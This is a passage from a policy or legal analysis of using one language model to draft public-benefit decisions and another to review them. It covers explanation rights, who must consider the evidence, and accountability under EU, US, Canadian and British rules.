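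It is less clear whether a reviewing model would count separately. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence the outcome, for example because they only improve work that a person has already completed, and the supplier is the first to assess whether the exemption applies. A supplier might describe a reviewing model in those terms. But a model wrote Keller's draft, and the official signed it after seeing that it had passed review. A reviewing model materially influences the outcome when its verdict determines which drafts get a careful reading, even if it doesn't change the text.

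The right under Article 86 also works only on request. Carnat therefore stresses the separate duty to tell people that such a system is involved, since few would ask about a system they didn't know was being used. The Act became law in 2024, but its duties take effect in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems. Anyone relying on Article 86 would first have to establish that it already applied to the decision about them.

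### Whether a model can write the reasons

Explanations of this kind describe the system, but administrative law also requires reasons for the individual decision. A language model can produce those in seconds, and Carullo sees this as a solution to the opacity of AI. An agency would train a model on its past decisions, and the model would produce a reasoned text instead of a bare yes or no. In Carullo's example, a model trained on environmental assessments writes a full analysis of whether a new project suits its location.

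An official would then check that the text is accurate and legally sound before adopting it. The agency would publish the code and the anonymised training data, and identify the past decisions most similar to the new one. Carullo argues that people would receive fuller reasons than officials give today, and that courts could review the decision as usual because the agency is responsible for whatever it signs.

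In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) reject generated reasons. They imagine software that awards points for the words in a disability claim, with 100 points needed to qualify. The software deducts 50 points if the claimant can walk, but only 25 if they need a walking frame and can manage just 300 feet. Machine learning then adds exceptions, deducting 20 points for one group and 30 for another, and then adds exceptions to those exceptions, until nobody can describe the system in words.

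A chatbot could still write a persuasive letter about the walking frame, modelled on past decisions. The letter would fit the result without revealing how the software had reached it. Pasquale and Malgieri consider this a fatal flaw even if the chatbot invents nothing, because due process requires the actual grounds for the decision.

Their objection is strongest when one system decides and another explains. In Carullo's design, the same model writes the analysis and the conclusion. This may bring the explanation closer to the actual basis for the decision, but the two can still differ because a model's account of its own output can be wrong. People also give reasons that differ from their real motives, but an official who has read the file and adopts the reasons as their own can answer questions about them and change the decision if the reasons prove unsound.

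Pasquale and Malgieri add that writing out the reasons for a decision can change it. A judge who has to set out the argument may discover that it does not work. If a model supplies the argument, the judge loses that opportunity. If Keller's official had tried to explain in writing why seven months was too short, they would have had to look up the rule.

A reviewing model that reads only the finished letter can check whether the stated reasons are lawful and supported by the file, but not whether they are the real ones. The agency can learn a little more by changing a fact and running the first model again. If the letter refuses Keller because only seven months have passed since the injury, the agency could change the injury date so that fourteen have passed. If the model still drafts a refusal but gives a different reason, the first reason did not determine the result. If the model drafts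 an award instead, the reason mattered, though others may have mattered too.

Pasquale and Malgieri would also treat awards and refusals differently. They would allow software to speed up the clearest awards, but never to refuse a claim that is at all plausible. They cite a study of about a million American disability claims, in which 36% succeeded at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 people waited for benefits they were due. Under their rule, a reviewing model could flag Keller's refusal and send it back to an official, but if the model passed the refusal, that should not count against her.

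Galetta and Hofmann are more optimistic about automation, although they share the worry that software may reconstruct reasons that differ from the real ones. They argue that AI can help authorities meet the EU's standards of good administration, which include impartiality and a decision within a reasonable time. If software drafts a decision quickly, officials have more time to hear the person concerned. EU law also requires authorities to consider all the relevant information, and software can search more of it than an official.

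Their condition is that the reasons state which information the system used, how it processed that information and how the output influenced the decision. An evidence bundle like the one *The Chancellor Trap* recommends would show which information the system used, but not whether the specialist's letter affected the output. An official would still have to weigh the letter and explain the result.

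### Who has to consider the evidence

*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses Nevada's plan for AI to recommend decisions in unemployment appeals and supply the analysis behind them. Under the plan, a referee who disagrees with a recommendation revises it, and the department investigates the discrepancy. This is a good way to find faults in the software, but if the department investigates only disagreements, a busy referee has a reason to agree with the AI.

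A mistake at this stage can also be hard to undo. Pasquale quotes experts who warn that a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. A court might therefore have to accept a finding of fact that a model wrote and the referee barely checked.

One defence of the system is that judges have long relied on clerks to draft for them. Pasquale replies that a clerk applies the law with some experience of the world, while a model predicts words. This will not convince a reader who thinks only the quality of the draft matters. Pasquale also replies that in some cases the law requires the decision-maker to examine the material personally, regardless of what models can do.

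In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had to consider people's representations about a sacred site before deciding whether to protect it, but relied on a summary instead. The judges ruled that this was not enough. Justice Kiefel said that a minister who reads only a summary of the representations is considering "someone else's view of them". Assistants could help the minister find the facts and arguments, but the minister had to know what the representations said.

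The duty in that case came from a particular statute, and Pasquale accepts that it has practical limits. A later case involved more than 700 pages of submissions. It would be excessive to make a minister read every page, but reasonable to expect them to read the core arguments. In Keller's case, the specialist's forecast could decide the claim, so an official should read it even if two models have already processed it.

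*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a 2026 legal opinion commissioned by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, applies similar reasoning to the Home Office's AI tools for summarising asylum interviews and searching policy. According to the lawyers, it is not enough for an AI tool to have taken a point into account if the official has not properly considered it. If officials rely on a summary that leaves out relevant evidence and don't read the original, their decisions may be unlawful.

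The same applies to a second model. If Keller's reviewer had processed the specialist's letter, rated it unimportant and passed the draft, the agency still could not claim to have considered the letter, because no official had done so.

The lawyers also argue that, before adopting AI tools, the Home Office has a heightened duty to investigate their accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias and the alternatives to AI. They found no clear guidance that officials must read all the source material. In April 2026 the minister told Parliament that caseworkers must do so, which answers part of that criticism but does not show that caseworkers have the time.

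The lawyers treat the pilots' 9% figure for faulty summaries as a measure of the risk to applicants, but specialists removed those summaries before any decision-maker saw them. The lawyers' opinion is also advice to a campaign group, and a court could disagree with it.

### Whether the claimant should see the verdict

The lawyers conclude that asylum seekers have a right to know that AI is involved in their claims and how, and to receive the summaries it produces. The Home Office had said, in response to a freedom of information request, that it would not tell applicants about the summary tool because the tool is only an aid and officials still review the full transcript. An agency could make the same argument for not disclosing a reviewing model.

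The case for disclosure is strongest for summaries, as the Open Rights Group's lawyers acknowledge, because applicants know what they told the interviewer and can correct mistakes. A pass with no explanation gives Keller nothing to correct. It could also do harm, because a letter saying that a second AI system had found no problem might persuade her not to appeal. If the agency mentions the pass, it should also tell her what the reviewer checked, for example that "the letter is polite and its facts match the file", which sounds much less conclusive than "passed".

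An overridden warning is more useful to her. The strong reviewer from the earlier example flags 8,750 of 100,000 drafts, of which 4,000 are wrong. Suppose officials correct 90% of the wrong drafts and leave the 4,750 correct ones unchanged. They have then overridden 5,150 flags, and 400 of those drafts, or 7.8%, are wrong, compared with only 1.1% of the drafts that the reviewer passed. A decision that went out despite a warning is therefore about seven times as likely to be wrong as one that the reviewer passed.

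European law offers some support for disclosing such warnings. Carnat reads Article 86 as requiring agencies to reveal how far officials disregarded or overrode a system's output. A warning could also help in court. Galetta and Hofmann describe a 2014 customs case in which the Court of Justice ruled that violating the right to be heard invalidates a decision only if the outcome could otherwise have been different. If Keller never had a chance to respond, a warning about a missing medical forecast would be good evidence that her answer might have changed the decision.

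The main argument against disclosure is that most overridden flags are false alarms. In the example, 4,750 people could receive a warning about a correct decision, and some would spend months on a hopeless appeal. The agency could reduce this problem by disclosing only flags on refusals, along with the official's reason for overriding each one. A reason such as "The specialist's letter concerns an earlier injury" would settle the matter for some claimants and give others something specific to challenge, and the official would have to read the letter to write it.

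Disclosure could also change how the agency sets up its reviewing model. Every overridden flag would become possible evidence in an appeal, so managers would have a reason to make the model flag less. The number of overridden flags would then fall whether or not the decisions had improved, and the agency would need its random sample of passed drafts to tell the difference.

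## Who is accountable when a model does the checking

People and organisations have to answer for the mistake when a reviewing model approves a wrongful refusal, because nobody can discipline the model or call it before a parliamentary committee. Laws and government policies give duties to the agency, its officials and the suppliers of the models. These rules rarely mention one model checking another, so an agency often has to work out how the rules apply.

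### European duties that start in December 2027

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them; systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits; and systems that help judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case.

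Agencies were due to take on these duties on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The new date for high-risk uses of this kind is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The right to an explanation under Article 86 is in a part of the Act that has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the rules defining those systems were also postponed.

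Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. Under Article 26, the agency must assign this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A reviewing model can help them, but the agency cannot appoint it as the overseer. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

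Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if the harm occurs. For Keller's agency, the obvious harm is a wrongful refusal that both models miss. The 2026 amendments let agencies reuse parts of their data protection assessments for this purpose, but an assessment written mainly about the security of medical records may not cover catch rates.

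A supplier might argue that its reviewing model is exempt because it only improves finished work. The supplier would have to document that argument, show it to authorities on request, and register the system. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and profiling includes evaluating their health. A model that judges whether Keller's injury will last twelve months arguably does that. Another amendment states that AI used solely for purposes such as quality control is not a "safety component". This matters for products such as machinery, but it does not exempt models that review benefits decisions, because benefits systems are high-risk whether or not safety is at stake.

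An agency can also take on a supplier's duties. If it adapts a general-purpose chatbot to check benefit decisions, the Act may treat the agency as the provider of a new high-risk system. The European Union strengthened the original supplier's duty to help in such cases, so the supplier must hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the supplier clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so an agency should read the terms before it starts building.

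A provider also needs a written agreement with each company whose model it builds into a high-risk system. Each company can describe its own model's weaknesses, but neither is likely to know how often the two models fail on the same claims. Only the agency, or a contractor that runs both models for it, can measure that.

### What American federal agencies must do

In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum also known by its number, M-25-21, is the main document governing federal agencies' use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued it in April 2025 to replace a memorandum from the Biden administration.

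The strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or other significant effects. OMB presumes that AI used as a principal basis for benefit decisions is high-impact, and human oversight does not change that. Keller's first model would clearly qualify, but her reviewing model is harder to classify. If officials sign almost everything it passes, its output is a principal basis for the refusal, but if they read every file regardless, it might not be. An agency that rejects the presumption for a particular use must give its chief AI officer written reasons and publish a summary.

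OMB sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. The second column applies them to a reviewing model.

| Minimum practice | What it could mean for a reviewing model |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Run it on drafts with known errors, even if the supplier won't share its code or data |
| Impact assessment | Compare its costs and its effect on claimants with those of existing checks |
| Continued monitoring | Have people re-examine a sample of the drafts it passed |
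| Training | Teach officials what a pass does and does not cover |
| Human oversight | Decide who can switch it off, and what happens to drafts in the meantime |
| Appeals | Give claimants a timely review by a person |
| Feedback | Let officials and the public report wrong verdicts |

The impact assessment also ties the decision to named people. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment and note any gaps. The official who accepts the risk receives those comments and signs. No senior official was responsible for the exercise when HMRC suspended child benefit payments on the basis of faulty flight data, and a signature would at least have given the auditors someone to question.

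A chief AI officer can waive a practice if it would make the system less safe overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with a large backlog might well make the second argument. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them, but agencies should still apply the practices where they can. A pilot is the best time to measure how many errors a reviewing model misses, so an agency that skipped the testing would learn little from one.

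Agencies had until April 2026 to document the practices for existing systems or stop using those systems. The IRS evidently missed the deadline, since it told auditors in September that it would complete impact assessments for high-impact systems already in use.

The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant like Keller could not sue an agency for ignoring it. Its definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows human-written rules, such as Robodebt's income averaging. So a language model that checked Robodebt's letters could have needed an impact assessment, while the averaging itself would not have.

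Some states have their own laws. A 2023 Connecticut law requires an inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use, and an impact assessment before an agency introduces a new one. A 2025 Texas law requires agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. A reviewing model that claimants never interact with would appear in Connecticut's inventory, but the Texas law would probably not cover it.

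### Who may decide a claim in an American state

State agencies decide claims for unemployment insurance and food assistance, but federal rules reserve certain tasks for merit staff. These are public employees whom the state hires and promotes for ability and protects from political pressure. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, trace the requirement to 1939, when Congress responded to reports of late payments and political appointments in the new unemployment offices. The Century Foundation's *Merit Staffing in State Employment Service and Unemployment Insurance Programs* credits the system with preventing patronage and favouritism.

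The U.S. Department of Labor's *States' Ability to Exercise Flexibility in Staffing Models* (2021) contains the current list of unemployment insurance tasks that only merit staff may do: advising claimants on their own eligibility, analysing the facts to decide a claim, making the decision, and directly supervising people who do these things. Automated systems may not determine that a claimant committed fraud or was overpaid. States may hire contractors to audit past decisions if the contractors send any question about eligibility to merit staff.

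A reviewing model fits that last provision well if it examines decisions after they go out and passes its flags to merit staff. Its position is less clear when it checks a case before the decision. An official who reads the file and uses the model's verdict as a prompt has analysed the facts, but if the official only glances at the pass and signs, as in Keller's case, the two models have done most of the analysis that the rules reserve for merit staff.

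Ho and colleagues argue that federal guidance on automation contradicts itself. The Department of Labor's 2012 handbook accepts that some states let software decide limited issues, such as whether a claimant is available for work, as long as the facts "lead to only one conclusion". They read the 2021 list as ruling out most automation of this kind. The conflict may be narrower, because most of the 2021 letter is about whether state employees or contractors should do a task, and it expressly bars automated systems only from finding fraud and overpayments. A state's lawyers would still have to guess which reading the department would enforce.

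The handbook's test also has a weakness that a reviewing model would share. In Keller's case, if the rule requires twelve months and the only evidence is that seven have passed, the facts in the draft lead to only one conclusion. The case becomes arguable only when somebody finds the specialist's letter.

The rules for food assistance are no clearer. A study commissioned by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) concluded that a merit worker must make the final decision on every case, although the regulation it relied on does not use the words "final decision". *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo from the USDA's Food and Nutrition Service, lists simple software that states can introduce after notifying the department, such as a program that processes reports from households whose circumstances have not changed. States need advance approval for AI and for other software not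 on the list. The memo's examples include technology that flags case records for extra review, which fairly describes a reviewing model. To get approval, a state must explain how it will monitor accuracy, how the technology affects merit staff, and how it will audit individual actions when somebody appeals.

States have often had to choose between these rules and federal deadlines. During the pandemic, unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims. One state estimated it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for their benefits. Many states turned to automation despite the legal uncertainty.

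Ho and colleagues want agencies to evaluate each system instead of relying on a fixed division between human and automated work. They argue that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process. The evaluation should also compare the system with people, they argue, because human decisions are far from perfect. Under the federal standard for unemployment decisions, for example, a state's work is acceptable if 75% of sampled claims pass a quality audit. A reviewing model that missed some errors could still improve on that state's process, but the state would have to measure both to know.

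The federal government has since relaxed some of the staffing rules. OPM (2025), the federal personnel office, advised states that they can choose their own staffing methods unless another law requires a particular one. Food assistance has such a law, and USDA is still reviewing how it fits with OPM's advice. Meanwhile, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) invites states to propose trials in which other workers certify applicants.

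State employment offices, which help people find jobs, no longer need any merit staff. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Announcing the Publication of the Wagner-Peyser Act Employment Service Staffing Final Rule* (2026) ended that requirement from 19 October 2026, on the ground that the statute never authorised it. The same argument would be harder to make for unemployment insurance, because the Social Security Act mentions merit standards. These changes concern which people may do the work, and none authorises a model to decide a claim.

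A reviewing model's instructions can work like rules, so a contractor who wrote them could affect more claimants than any single official. If merit staffing is meant to keep politics and favouritism out of decisions, merit staff should write or approve those instructions.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal departments have had to follow since 2020, requires stronger safeguards for systems that could do more harm. A department answers a questionnaire about the system, and the score determines which of four levels the system falls under. Software can make the decision alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. From level II upwards, the department must also tell people in plain language that it uses automation and have qualified experts review the system.

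The directive covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it, so it could apply to a reviewing model. Its requirements would depend on the level of the decision. The effects of a level II decision are likely to be short and reversible, while those of a level III decision are lasting and difficult to reverse. Keller's case could fit either level, because an appeal could restore her benefit but she might lose her home while she waited. If the department settled on level II, one model could draft her refusal, another could approve it, and software could send it. At level III, a person would have to decide the claim, however accurate the reviewing model was.

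The expert review examines the system's design, usually before launch, and a model that checks individual drafts cannot replace it. An expert could have noticed that Keller's reviewer had no instruction to check the law.

### Which models British departments use

Britain relies more on publication. GOV.UK Chat has a public record of how it works because of the country's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains that central departments must publish a record for any tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The requirement is government policy, not a statutory duty. Departments began applying it in phases in March 2024, and the public collection held 59 records by May 2025. That month the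 Government Digital Service revised the template, partly to suit language models that departments buy ready-made.

A reviewing model that passes or blocks draft decisions should appear in such a record. A department could argue that a model which only audits old decisions has too little influence to be included. Even a published record may be vague about the checker. The record for GOV.UK Chat, for example, described the guardrail's model as "another LLM".

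In 2026 the government stated that it does not centrally track which models departments use. This makes it harder to tell whether two models are independent. Suppose one department uses a model to summarise medical assessments, and another uses one to check benefit decisions based on those summaries. If both contracts are for versions of the same model, the second department is paying for something close to a model checking its own work, and neither department may realise it.

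A central list could also show how many services depend on one model and so could fail together after a faulty update. It would need to name the underlying model as well as the product, because a supplier can sell an adapted version of another company's model under its own brand. Useful entries would also give the exact version, any extra training, the date of each change, and whether the model drafts or reviews. Departments could use the list to decide which pairs of models to test first. The list alone would not prove that two models make different mistakes, since models from rival companies often share errors.

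### When the reviewing model passes a wrongful refusal

The agency is accountable to Keller. If a tribunal found the refusal of her claim unlawful, it could overturn the decision without working out which model had failed, and the agency could not defend itself by blaming a supplier. It is still worth finding out who was at fault inside the agency, because that determines what has to change before the next claimant's case.

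The official who signed has some responsibility, but how much depends on what the agency made possible. With 11 minutes for a ninety-page file, the official would have had about seven seconds per page. An official who ignored a clear flag would be more responsible than one who trusted a pass that managers had told staff to trust.

The suppliers of the two models could easily blame each other, or the agency. The first could say that language models are known to make mistakes and that the agency arranged a second check for that reason. In Keller's case, the second supplier would have a good argument that its model did what the instructions asked, since the letter was polite and its facts matched the file.

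Contracts settle many questions of accountability in advance. An agency could require each supplier to give notice before changing a model, to help investigate failures, and to catch a minimum share of errors in tests on the agency's own cases. But a contract mainly protects the agency. When Deloitte repaid part of its fee for the Australian welfare audit, the money went to the department that had hired it, not to people whose payments had wrongly stopped.

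Claimants would struggle to recover money from a supplier directly. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, but not a lost benefit payment. In 2025, the European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

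To find out what went wrong, an investigator would need records of both the individual case and the system. The table's last column gives a judgment about who should answer for each finding.

| Record | What it might show about Keller's refusal | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewing model's instructions | They covered only tone and matching facts | The manager who approved them |
| The rules supplied to the model | The text left out expected months | The staff who maintain the rules |
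| The pages each model received | The specialist's letter was missing | Whoever ran the scanning or search |
| Test results from before launch | The model missed most wrongful refusals | The official who accepted the risk |
| Every verdict, including repeat runs | Somebody reran the check until the draft passed | That person, and the manager who allowed it |
| The exact version of each model | A supplier had changed its model without notice | The supplier, under its contract |
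| The official's workload and time on the case | Nobody could have read the file | The managers who set the workload |

The agency has to save the outputs themselves, because rerunning the models later may give a different verdict, and a supplier may have withdrawn the version the agency used. Saving the instructions is just as important, because without them nobody could tell whether Keller's reviewer had failed to check the law or had never been instructed to.

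Agencies also have to keep these records long enough for people to challenge decisions. Article 26 of the AI Act will require agencies to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An agency that refused Keller in September and kept the log for only six months could delete it in March, perhaps before anyone had heard her appeal. Robodebt began in 2015, but the court orders in *Amato*, which found that one of its debts had no proper basis, did not come until 2019. The records contain medical details, so keeping them for years carries a privacy risk. An agency could reduce that risk by storing references to pages in the case file instead of copying them.

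### Whether outsiders can find out

Records help claimants only if someone outside the agency can learn that the records exist. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain documents about a system through the authority that enforces the Act. Members of the public usually have to rely on freedom of information laws.

A British tribunal considered such a request in *Elsbury v Information Commissioner* (2025). Thomas Elsbury, a tax adviser, suspected that HMRC was using generative AI in its letters to companies that had claimed tax credits for research and development. When he asked, HMRC first replied that it held relevant information but would not release it, because doing so could make tax harder to collect. It later refused to confirm or deny that it held any. The Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom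 of information law, sided with HMRC.

The tribunal ruled for Elsbury and ordered HMRC to confirm or deny whether it held the information. It thought that leaving taxpayers in doubt could damage trust and discourage companies from making legitimate claims. Refusing to confirm also protected very little, since HMRC had already admitted holding information.

The ruling does not oblige agencies to announce that they use AI, and it does not bind other tribunals because it is a first-level decision. HMRC could also still argue that particular details should stay secret. That argument would be stronger for a model that looks for fraud, since criminals might adapt to its criteria, than for one that checks whether officials applied the twelve-month rule correctly.
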